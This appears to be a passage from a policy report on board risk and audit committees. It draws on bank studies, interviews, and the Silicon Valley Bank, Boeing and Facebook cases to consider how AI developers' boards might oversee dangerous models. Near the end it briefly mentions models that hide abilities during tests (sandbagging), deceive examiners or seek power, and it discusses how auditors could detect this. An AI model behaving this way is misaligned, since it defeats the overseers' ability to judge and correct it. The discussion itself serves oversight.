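| Bank A | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Bank B | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who looked only at average risk would conclude that the committees had no effect, even though each bank had been $3 billion away from its target and is now exactly on it. Counting delayed launches would be a poor test of an AI developer's committee for the same reason, since a good committee might delay one model and clear another that overly cautious managers had held back.

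A useless committee would also leave average risk unchanged, so that result alone can't confirm this theory. Researchers can't see each board's target, so Stulz and colleagues used an indirect measure, the Sharpe ratio, which is the return on a bank's shares above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the shares. If a committee stops a bank from taking risks that don't bring enough extra return, the ratio should rise. It was higher at banks with expert voluntary committees, but it did not rise significantly at banks that had to set one up. The theory explains why a good committee might not lower risk, but there is little sign that the required committees were good by this measure either.

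### Whose level of risk

The benefit of even a perfect committee is limited by the risk target it enforces. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and when a bank fails, deposit insurance, other banks and the wider economy bear part of the losses. The public would therefore often prefer less risk than shareholders would.

Suppose the public would accept a possible loss of $3 billion at each of the two banks. The committees lower Bank A's possible loss from $8 billion to $5 billion, which helps the public, but raise Bank B's from $2 billion to $5 billion, which hurts it. The public may still gain overall, because very large losses tend to do disproportionate damage. If the damage to outsiders grows with the square of the excess over $3 billion, the total falls from 25 units, all from Bank A, to 8 units, 4 from each bank. But if there were six cautious banks for every reckless one,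 the total would rise from 25 to 28. Whether committees that serve shareholders help everyone else thus depends partly on how many companies were being more careful than their shareholders wanted.

Bank regulators limit the risk targets that boards can choose by setting minimum levels of capital and running stress tests, and the risk committee works within those limits. Yilmaz (2023) studied what happened when the 2018 law loosened these rules. Between 2015 and early 2020, the large banks affected by the change became riskier and posed a greater danger to the financial system, while their profits rose and their compliance costs fell. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets still had to have a risk committee, and Silicon Valley Bank had one when it failed in 2023. The study covers the whole package of changes, so it can't isolate the committees' part. But the rise in risk is what one would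 expect if the committees were enforcing their boards' targets and the looser rules let boards choose higher ones.

AI developers have no equivalent of capital requirements. In the earlier pathogen test example, even a well-informed committee would approve the launch if it served only shareholders, because waiting would cost the company more than its own expected loss, which leaves out losses to outsiders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but they have wide discretion over how much weight to give it. A law could leave less to directors' discretion by setting a target, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model will help someone cause mass deaths, and requiring the committee to judge each launch against it.

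## Interviews and surveys on how committees work

Researchers have interviewed committee members and the auditors and managers who appear before them, mostly at listed companies, to learn what happens in meetings. Statistical studies can count members and meetings but can't show this. The interviewees described both real scrutiny and ceremony, often on the same committee. Outsiders could seldom have distinguished the two using public documents.

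### Ceremony and scrutiny

Spira (1999), in *Ceremonies of Governance*, asked why large British companies had set up audit committees when there was so little evidence that they worked. Drawing on accounts from people involved, Spira suggested that the committees were partly ceremonial. They displayed a concern for good governance, which made a company look legitimate and helped it obtain resources. In an earlier thesis, Spira (1998) wrote that the committees mainly produce comfort: the members agree among themselves, their agreement reassures the board, and the published accounts reassure investors.

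In *Audit Committees*, a review of 20 studies, Brennan and Kirwan (2015) report that Spira saw members' questioning at audit committee meetings as a performance that rarely went deep. Spira still thought a passive committee could do some good. These two views can fit together, although Brennan and Kirwan see a contradiction. A manager who expects even a weak question may check the figures before the meeting, but this stops working once managers learn that the committee will accept any confident answer.

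Yves Gendron, Jean Bédard and Maurice Gosselin studied committees at three Canadian companies in 2004 and came to a more favourable conclusion, that the meetings were "not mere rituals". One member described constantly pressing the outside auditors, to make clear that they answered to the committee and not to management. But the researchers chose committees that seemed effective, so their findings show what a good committee can do rather than what is typical.

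For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, the largest of these early studies, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 audit committee members at American listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They divided the committees' work into six areas and found evidence of both substantive monitoring and ceremony in each. Many members said they tried to avoid joining committees that existed for show. Answers differed most noticeably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined before the act and those who joined after it.

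Labeling a whole committee substantive or symbolic may therefore be a mistake. An AI developer's committee might question executives closely about protecting a model from theft, which resembles problems its members know from other companies, but accept a one-page summary of the biological tests.

### How members judge themselves

In 2006 Gendron and Bédard examined how audit committee members come to see their committees as effective. Members said they counterbalanced management's power, for instance by making managers respond to internal auditors' recommendations. They rarely had to settle disputes between managers and the outside auditors. They saw this as a sign of strength, because they believed both sides knew the committee was there and so resolved their differences before the meeting.

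An audit committee may see few disputes because nobody tells it about them. Vivien Beattie, Stella Fearnley and Tony Hines found that British audit committees took no part in 25% of discussions about audit issues and 35% of those about financial reporting. The finance director and the audit partner handled these between themselves. In Malaysia, Zalailah Salleh and Jenny Stewart found that auditors and managers often negotiated over contentious accounting, and took a dispute to the committee only if it was very material and they could not resolve it.

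The same ambiguity would arise at an AI developer. Suppose its safety team raises twelve objections to launches in a year and none reaches the board committee. Managers may have fixed all twelve problems because they expected the committee to ask about them, in which case the committee did a great deal of good without debating any of them. But the committee did no good if managers instead persuaded the team to drop its objections. The directors could honestly give an interviewer the same account in both cases, so someone would have to trace each objection from the safety team's files to its outcome to find out which had happened.

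Committee members also can't report problems they were never told about. In autumn 2014, Blue Bell's directors would probably have told an interviewer that food safety was under control, because managers had not told them about the positive listeria tests.

Committee members' claims about their own effort are also hard to check. The NC State ERM Initiative's *Audit Committee Member Survey* covered about 280 members during the financial crisis, and 75% said the crisis had made them more hands-on with management. They had an obvious reason to say so at the time, and the survey did not measure what they did.

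### What auditors saw before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Outside auditors can correct some of these biases because they attend the meetings of many different committees. In a 2002 study by Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright, based on 36 interviews with auditors, the auditors were mostly unimpressed with the committees. They met the committees regularly and told them about major disagreements with management, but they thought many members lacked the expertise for the job. They said members asked basic questions and lacked the power to resolve contentious issues. At meetings, the auditors reported to the committee and got little discussion in return.

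The same researchers interviewed 30 auditors for a follow-up study published in 2010, who said committees were more active, expert and powerful than before the act. But many said that management still had the most influence over which audit firm a company hired or dismissed, although the act had given that decision to the committee. The auditors may also have become less candid, since they had more reason to speak well of committees once committees had the legal power to appoint them.

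Members' habits seem to have changed less than the rules. Marie-Soleil Tremblay and Gendron found in 2011 that some members resisted the reforms that followed the Enron scandal or complied only superficially. But committees did stop making it a priority to bargain down the audit fee, because they had come to see that a cheaper audit might be worse. Researchers at Canada's Smith School of Business similarly concluded that new duties and rules on expertise and independence had changed committee members less than inspections had changed auditors. Audit firms began to reward partners who did well in inspections. Committee members face no comparable inspection, which may partly explain the difference.

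A law can also give a committee duties it has no means of carrying out. *Audit committee role* (2019) drew on interviews with 33 people who attended audit committee meetings at listed companies in Tunisia. It concluded that the committees lacked the means to meet their legal objectives, so their work was likely to be ceremonial. For an AI developer, those means would include staff who work for the directors and can interpret a model's test results.

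### Taking on an unfamiliar risk

A legislature might assign model safety to the audit committees that listed companies already have. Those committees took on cybersecurity in a similar way, when few of their members understood it. For *Redefining Perceived Boundaries* (2025), Cunningham, Stein and colleagues interviewed 29 audit committee members, each from a different American listed company, about cybersecurity, company-wide risk management, and environmental and social reporting. Most of the interviews took place between September 2021 and March 2022, and five members gave second interviews in 2024. Of the 29, 86% chaired their committee and four also sat on a risk committee.

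Two of the researchers separately classified how each committee had responded to each risk, and a third settled the differences. They measured their initial agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their kappa score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If they would have agreed 40% of the time by chance, a score of 0.80 would mean they agreed 88% of the time. A high kappa means the researchers read the transcripts in the same way, but it doesn't measure how accurately the members described their work. Cunningham and colleagues asked for detailed examples to discourage exaggeration. But they found some participants through their own networks and others through the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group that helped fund the study, so the sample probably overrepresents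 conscientious directors.

The interviews covered 74 decisions about who should oversee a new risk. The audit committee took on oversight willingly in 23 cases and reluctantly in 17. It shared oversight with another committee in 6, and left it to another committee or the full board in 28. Reluctant members called their committee a "dumping ground" for anything that didn't fit elsewhere.

Willing committee members later looked for training on the new risk, while reluctant ones tended to rely on what they already knew or on general webcasts from accounting firms. A few reluctant committees avoided detailed discussion of the risk and passed it back to the full board, although their companies had stated in public documents that the committee was responsible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outsiders would probably see no difference between a willing committee and a reluctant one. A law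 that assigned model safety to an existing committee could easily produce a reluctant one.

One company left cybersecurity to its full board, which spent 45 minutes a year on it. The audit committee's chair thought this was far too little. Other members said full boards have too many topics to go deeply into any of them.

All six cases of shared oversight occurred at companies with a risk committee. Some members liked the arrangement because it relieved an overloaded audit committee, but they worried that both committees would do the same work, or that each would assume the other was doing it. Some held joint meetings to prevent this. At one company, the two chairs and senior managers reviewed the agendas together about a month ahead. That schedule suits a risk that changes slowly, but an AI developer would also need a way to convene the directors within days of a bad test result.

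### Signs of a working committee

The interviews suggest looking at who controls the committee's agenda. A finance director told Spira that managers tried to control the committee by manipulating its agenda, while the outside auditors tried to counterbalance them. In Tapestry Networks' *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020), audit committee chairs described preparing for meetings by consulting managers, other directors and the outside auditor. Managers are worth consulting because they know what has happened since the last meeting, but if the chair hears only from them, a worrying test result may never reach the agenda.

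Private sessions with the committee give people a chance to disagree with their bosses. In Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024), one member complained that 28 managers had attended the last meeting. A safety researcher would find it hard to contradict an executive in front of that audience. Rittenberg found in *Interacting with audit committees*, a report based on a 2015 survey of internal auditors, that auditors in some regions seldom got to meet the committee without management. These sessions probably work best when they are routine, because asking for one signals that something is wrong.

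Committee members have limited time for scrutiny. Two of the members Cunningham and colleagues interviewed said the work for one company takes 250 to 300 hours a year, and a third chair's meetings usually lasted about three hours. Committees in the study met eight times a year on average, so three-hour meetings would give them about 24 hours together. If an AI developer's committee spent half of that time on model launches and there were twelve launches a year, it would have one hour for each.

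More hours don't guarantee better scrutiny. One chair feared that a risk review has substance the first time, then "becomes routine, then it becomes rote". Committees may also spend their hours on the wrong things. They depend on information reaching them, but *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), a survey of members, found that information and communication was among the areas that received the least time.

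The choice of members can weaken a committee before it first meets. Cunningham and colleagues found that a director who wants a new committee usually starts by discussing the idea privately with the board's chair. The nominating committee then considers who should serve on it, and the full board often gets involved only at the end. If the chief executive also chairs the board, the person the committee is meant to check could shape it from the start.

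The table suggests records that could reveal each sign at an AI developer, and how those records might mislead.

| Sign | Record to examine | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agenda | Drafts showing who added or removed each item | Managers may have kept an item out before the first draft |
| Private sessions | Dates, length and who attended | Staff may stay silent if they expect the chair to repeat what they say |
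| Questions before a decision | Questions, answers and later changes to the launch plan | Good preparation by managers may leave little to ask |
| Time | Hours spent on each model, and when the papers arrived | A long presentation can use up the time for questions |
| Choice of members | Who first suggested each member, and their earlier ties | A friend of the chief executive may still ask hard questions |

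Companies rarely publish such records. An outside auditor with access to them, such as the one Illinois will require, could check them without relying on the directors' account.

### What AI experts wanted in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what practices AI developers should adopt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) They invited 92 people from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI developers. The survey predates all the AI laws and codes described earlier.

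| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86% | 6% | 0% |
| Outside audits of models before launch | 51 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Fewer people answered the question about the board committee because it was optional. The 81% agreement does not show especially strong support, because respondents agreed with nearly everything. The average practice on the list of 50 received 85% agreement, and only 4.5% of all ratings were negative. The difference between the board committee and internal audit is also too small to mean much with so few answers.

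Employees of AI developers rated a board risk committee higher than academics did and internal audit lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The survey described the internal audit team as independent of senior management, which might partly explain why employees rated it lower.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statement had increased agreement. It described a permanent committee of the board that "oversees the lab's risk management practices", but did not specify the committee's powers, what information it should receive or whether the law should require it. People could therefore agree with the statement whether they wanted directors to be able to block a launch or only to read a quarterly report.

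## Case reports: Silicon Valley Bank, Boeing and Facebook

Government investigators and judges can read the minutes, board papers and internal warnings that companies seldom publish, but usually only after something has gone badly wrong. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a legally required risk committee. Boeing had no board committee for aircraft safety until after two of its planes had crashed. A settlement with the US government required Facebook to set up a privacy committee, which is probably the closest precedent in the technology industry for a required safety committee at an AI developer.

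### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they began to doubt the bank.

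Silicon Valley Bank's Risk Committee was powerful in formal terms. Fortune (2023) reported that its seven members included the chairs of the board and of the board's other committees, and that it was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the chief risk officer.

After examining the bank in early 2022, however, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the directors that the committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present. Their letter, sent in May 2022, became public after the bank failed. The committee received limited and inconsistent reports and did not press for better ones. It also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the risk officer's performance, which undermined the purpose of having that officer report to directors. The board lacked people who had managed risk at a large bank.

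Internal audit, the third line, was also weak. It left the risk management function out of its 2020 and 2021 plans despite signs of trouble there, and the audit committee did not effectively challenge the omission. The committee also had not made clear what reports it needed.

The letter is unusually good evidence because the supervisors wrote it more than nine months before the bank failed, when they still considered its finances satisfactory and had no reason to look for someone to blame.

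The post of chief risk officer was empty by then. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review, reports that supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The officer left in April 2022, and the search for a successor lasted until December. In the meantime, a group of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of the federal rule but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement. A citation might not have filled the post any sooner, but supervisors could have demanded limits on the bank's risk-taking until it was filled.

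### What the Risk Committee knew

The committee did receive one important warning. The bank tracked a measure called the economic value of equity, which is what its assets are worth today minus what its liabilities are worth today:

economic value of equity = present value of assets − present value of liabilities

Silicon Valley Bank then estimated how far this value would fall if interest rates rose. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $98 billion at the end of 2021, and their average duration a year later was 6.2 years. Duration is roughly the percentage of its value that a bond loses when rates rise by one percentage point. A one-point rise would therefore cost the bank about $6 billion, compared with total equity of about $15.5 billion. By the end of 2022, the unrealized loss on these bonds had reached $15.2 billion.

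Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve found that reports of the breaches went to the Risk Committee, but found no evidence that the full board knew. The board's statement of acceptable risk covered only a short-term measure of income, and by that measure rising rates appeared to help the bank.

In April 2022 management responded to the breach by changing the model to assume that customers would leave their money in the bank for longer. Cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, so the longer they are expected to stay, the more they offset losses on bonds. With about $200 billion of deposits, adding one year to their assumed duration would reduce the estimated loss by about $2 billion for each percentage point that rates rose, without making the bank any safer. An AI developer whose model fails a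 safety test may be similarly tempted to revise the threshold, since that is quicker than fixing the model.

Something similar happened with the bank's tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. By the end of August 2022, the tests showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, management changed the assumptions, which cut the estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November.

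*SIVB*, by the blogger nongaap, reports from the bank's shareholder documents that the committee met 18 times in 2022, compared with its usual five to seven. A regulator who judged the committee by how often it met would have concluded that it had greatly improved.

Directors also chose not to cut executives' bonuses over weak risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes how the compensation committee relied solely on the chief executive's recommendations for other executives' pay. The committee knew about the weakness but feared that executives would leave if it reduced their bonuses. The bank paid cash bonuses for 2022 on March 10, 2023, the day it failed.

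On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when California closed the bank. By May, the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $16.1 billion. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

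### A court's view of the same committee

An August 2026 judgment put more weight on what the directors knew. A federal judge ruled against the bank's former parent company, which had sought to recover $1.71 billion it had on deposit there (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). The FDIC, which insures deposits and took over the bank, had argued that the parent shared responsibility for the bank's losses.

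Legge reports in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* that Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that the directors' finance, risk and compensation committees knew the bank was continuously breaking its interest-rate limit and failed to "effectively challenge" management. Bank policy required officers to produce a plan for reducing the risk, and they never did. The judge accepted expert evidence that the bank could have avoided at least $4.52 billion of losses by keeping within prudent limits. The expert assumed that the bank would have bought $32.7 billion less in long-term bonds during the first nine months of 2021.

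The committee could have made the most difference during that period. It had a written limit, a report that the limit had been broken and a policy requiring a plan, so it could have insisted on seeing the plan before the bank bought more bonds, even without foreseeing a bank run. The judge was deciding the parent company's liability, though, not that of individual directors. A separate FDIC suit names former executives and directors, and a judge allowed it to proceed in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025).

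Some critics think supervisors paid too much attention to governance. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting and should return to the core financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The inspector general partly agreed and recommended that examiners balance their interest in risk management processes with attention to financial risks. A regulator of AI developers could make the same mistake by closely checking a committee's charter and minutes without examining what the model can do.

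### Boeing before and after the crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, a Caremark claim like the one against Blue Bell's board. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against the directors proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, but many of them came from Boeing's own board records.

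Boeing shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial and legal risk. They said the board set aside no regular time for safety and had no channel for employees to bring safety concerns to it, so it depended on whatever managers chose to report.

After the Lion Air crash, managers told Boeing's directors that the plane was safe. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors considered an internal investigation but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs.

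Zurn found both halves of the claim strong enough to proceed. The first alleged that there was no safety oversight system before the Lion Air crash, and the second alleged that directors ignored warnings between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

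Gaps in Boeing's records hurt its directors. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports Zurn's reasoning that if the documents Boeing handed over contained nothing to clear the directors on a point, the court could conclude that no such evidence existed. The court could therefore treat an unrecorded discussion of safety as if it had never happened. Boards may respond by writing minutes that make their oversight look better than it was.

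In April 2019, Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to review aircraft design and production. In August, about five months after the second crash, it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The company also had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual businesses. That change may have done more than the committee to help bad news reach senior management.

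The shareholders and directors settled in November 2021. Insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million on the directors' behalf. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep at least three directors with safety-related experience, and to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. It also had to maintain an ombudsperson program for employees who do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The old board had lacked both directors who knew the subject and a way for employees to bypass their managers.

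### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some versions of the plane have an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that four bolts were missing from the door plug. Workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody had made the record that would have prompted a check that the bolts were back. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff. They also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented removed parts.

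In February 2024 an expert panel, convened by the FAA on Congress's orders, reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement to improve its program for preventing and detecting fraud.

By the time of the accident, Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years. Directors cannot check bolts, but they can ask whether internal audits keep finding the same fault and who is responsible for fixing it. The accident investigators examined the factory and the regulator in detail, but their findings do not establish whether the committee asked these questions. The committee may have prevented other accidents, or it may have focused on aircraft design while the problems were in production. The door plug accident shows only that a committee, expert directors and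 an ombudsperson were not enough to prevent a basic manufacturing error.

### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had been under a privacy order since 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused it of breaking that order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one. A court approved the new order, which lasts 20 years, in April 2020.

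Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held most of the shareholder votes and could have replaced the members of an ordinary committee. The order therefore specifies who chooses the privacy committee's members and limits how they can lose their seats.

A nominating committee of independent directors selects the members of Facebook's privacy committee. The members must also be independent and have experience in privacy and corporate compliance, according to the majority commissioners' statement (FTC, 2019). Facebook also had to change its charter to require two-thirds of shareholder votes to remove a member for good-faith work on the committee. Zuckerberg held more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a member for that reason alone.

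This protection is stronger than anything in the stock exchange rules, but committee members are also ordinary directors who must be re-elected. A shareholder with most of the votes can decline to re-elect them without giving a reason, so a director who wanted to stay on the board might still avoid opposing Zuckerberg.

Facebook's privacy committee reviews all material privacy decisions. Facebook must also appoint compliance officers to run its privacy program. According to the FTC announcement, the committee must approve their appointment and only the committee can remove them, so the chief executive cannot fire an officer for refusing to approve something.

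The order also requires Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to certify separately, every quarter, that the company is following the required privacy program, and every year that it is following the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties. Zuckerberg therefore has a personal reason to ask whether the company is complying, and cannot easily blame a subordinate for not telling him about a problem.

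An outside assessor approved by the FTC looks for gaps in Facebook's privacy program and reports to the committee each quarter, as Hunton's *Update FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* describes. The committee can dismiss the assessor only with the FTC's consent, according to the agency's fact sheet. The order also requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what management says. Silicon Valley Bank's Risk Committee had no comparable source of information of its own.

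Facebook must conduct and document a privacy review before it introduces a new or changed product. If a similar order covered the AI developer with the worrying pathogen test, staff would have to record the danger before Monday's launch, and the chief executive would later have to certify that the company had followed its safety program. The committee would review the matter and could dismiss a compliance officer who had ignored it. But the FTC's descriptions of the committee's powers do not include a veto over products, so the launch might still go ahead.

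### The FTC's accusations in 2023

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order and proposed to tighten it. The outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. The FTC considered these broad and serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, in which advocacy groups supported the FTC, the assessor had also said the program needed "substantial additional work".

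The FTC's other allegations are weaker evidence about the committee. The agency alleged that Facebook had promised to cut off app developers' access to users' private data when users had not opened the apps for 90 days, but had let developers continue to see it. In some cases this access lasted until mid-2020, only a few months after the court approved the order. The FTC also alleged that from December 2017 to July 2019, before the committee was required, coding errors had let children using Messenger Kids, an app for under-13s, talk to people their parents had not approved.

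The assessor's findings are therefore the main evidence about how the new system worked, and they are hard to interpret. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes that heavy redactions hide what the gaps were. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC had relied on the assessor's first report, from 2021, when a newer one was probably due within months. The timing matters because a large new program usually has more faults in its first year than in its third.

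Meta called the FTC's move a "political stunt" and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy program, according to Fox Business' *Meta faces blanket FTC ban over use of minors' data*. Meta also complained that the FTC had never raised its new theory in three years of regular contact. Spending is weak evidence that a program works, but the complaint about the FTC's silence deserves some weight, because a regulator that learns of gaps in 2021 can try to get them fixed before 2023.

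The assessor found the gaps, and the FTC learned about them. Without the order, Facebook might have had the same weaknesses without anyone outside the company knowing. It is unclear whether the committee, which was supposed to hear from the assessor every quarter, pressed management to fix the gaps.

The FTC's proposed changes suggest that it did not think oversight alone was enough. It wanted to forbid Meta from profiting from data about users under 18. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* explains that the FTC also wanted to stop the company from releasing new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. This would have given the outside assessor, rather than the directors, power over launches.

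Meta fought the proposal in court. In November 2023 a federal judge ruled that the FTC could pursue it through the agency's own procedure, and Meta then sued, arguing that the procedure was unconstitutional. The 2019 settlement did not depend on the outcome. In 2026 Meta is about six years into the order's 20-year term, and the order requires it to have the committee.

### How the failures compare

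The table sets the three companies against four common reasons why oversight fails.

| Reason | Silicon Valley Bank | Boeing before the second crash | Facebook under the 2019 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | In part: the board heard late about withdrawals, but the Risk Committee knew of the broken limit | Yes: directors received no regular reports on aircraft safety | Unclear, though the assessor had to report every quarter |
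| Missing expertise | Yes: directors lacked experience of risk at large banks | Probably: the settlement later added directors with safety experience | The order required relevant expertise |
| No action on warnings | Yes: the bank kept buying bonds while breaking its limit | Yes, according to the shareholders' allegations about the months after Lion Air | Unclear, because the assessor's findings are largely secret |
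| Late creation | No, but the chief risk officer's post was empty for months | Yes: the board created the committee after both crashes | Yes: the order followed years of privacy complaints |

A law can most easily fix the problem of committees being created too late, because it can require one before anything goes wrong. It can also require expertise, but the requirement has to be specific. The federal rule requires one committee member with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm, yet supervisors still found that Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not have enough relevant experience.

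Making sure directors get good information is harder. Boeing's directors heard too little because nobody was required to tell them, so a rule that the committee must receive test results would have helped. Silicon Valley Bank's directors did receive reports, but the reports were poor, and management had changed the assumptions behind the numbers. There, the rule would also have had to require someone outside management to explain every change in the test.

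Inaction is probably the hardest of the four to fix by law. The bank's committee had a written limit and knew management was breaking it. A law could require a specific response, such as stopping purchases until directors approve a plan, but supervisors would have to enforce it, and in this case they were slow as well.

### What failures cannot show

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong. Such cases can make even a useful committee look useless, so they are weak evidence that committees seldom work.

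Suppose that 900 companies have a risk committee and 100 do not. In a given period, 1% of the companies with a committee have a disaster, compared with 3% of those without, which makes nine disasters in the first group and three in the second. Someone who read all twelve investigations would find that three-quarters of the companies involved had a committee, even though companies with a committee had disasters only a third as often. To compare the rates, the reader would also need to know how many of the other 988 companies had a committee.

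The same problem affects the warning signs that investigators report. Silicon Valley Bank's committee held no private sessions with its risk officer, but this would not help predict failure if healthy banks skipped these sessions as often as failed ones. The number of unresolved findings and the share of uninsured deposits are more informative because the Federal Reserve compared them with figures from other banks. The uninsured share was 94% at Silicon Valley Bank and 41% at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

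Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Once people know that interest rates rose and customers withdrew their money, the broken limit stands out from the hundreds of other items that directors saw. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the review had the benefit of hindsight and took less than seven weeks. The review also warns that it is hard to work out from a single event how much each cause contributed. The Federal Reserve was also partly judging its own work, although it was quite critical of its supervisors.

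Successful committees leave much less evidence than failed ones. If Silicon Valley Bank's directors had stopped the bond purchases in early 2021, its profits would have been a little lower that year and nobody would have written a public report. An AI developer's committee that delayed a dangerous model might get no credit, since nobody could be sure that the model would have caused harm.

Case reports can still disprove a general claim. Silicon Valley Bank alone shows that a legal requirement, frequent meetings and a committee that hears the warning do not guarantee action. The cases also show how oversight fails, which statistics on hundreds of banks cannot. To learn how often it fails, researchers would need records from companies that avoided disaster. Aviation has some records of this kind because NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots and others to report close calls.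 A similar system for AI could collect reports of launches that committees delayed or changed, and of warnings they heard but overruled.

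## Internal audit and board oversight in AI developers' own documents

Internal auditors could help an AI developer's directors check what managers tell them about dangerous models. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to set up an internal audit unit, but few developers have promised one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared twelve developers' safety frameworks and found that seven did not provide for internal audit at all. Only two clearly gave the board or a board committee power over risk decisions. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has an unusual alternative, a trust that elects most of its directors.

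### What internal auditors could find

Schuett argues for internal audit partly because a developer's own tests can mislead it. The safety team may never test for a dangerous ability, and laboratory results may not predict what happens when millions of people use the model. The testers often built the model and want to release it, so they may unintentionally play down a bad result. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could recognise a test might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

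Auditors could examine how the safety team chooses its tests and compare them with the tests other developers run. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. If they had the technical skill, they could test whether the model is able to deceive its examiners. They could also hire outside specialists to try to break into the company's systems.

Having an internal audit unit is not enough to ensure that directors learn about risks. Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors could have told its directors that the reported fall in interest-rate risk was not real, but they had neglected risk management.

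Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive employees' warnings. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. An auditor does not answer to the head of research and can take the matter to the board. The information also stays inside the company, which matters if publishing it would be dangerous. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

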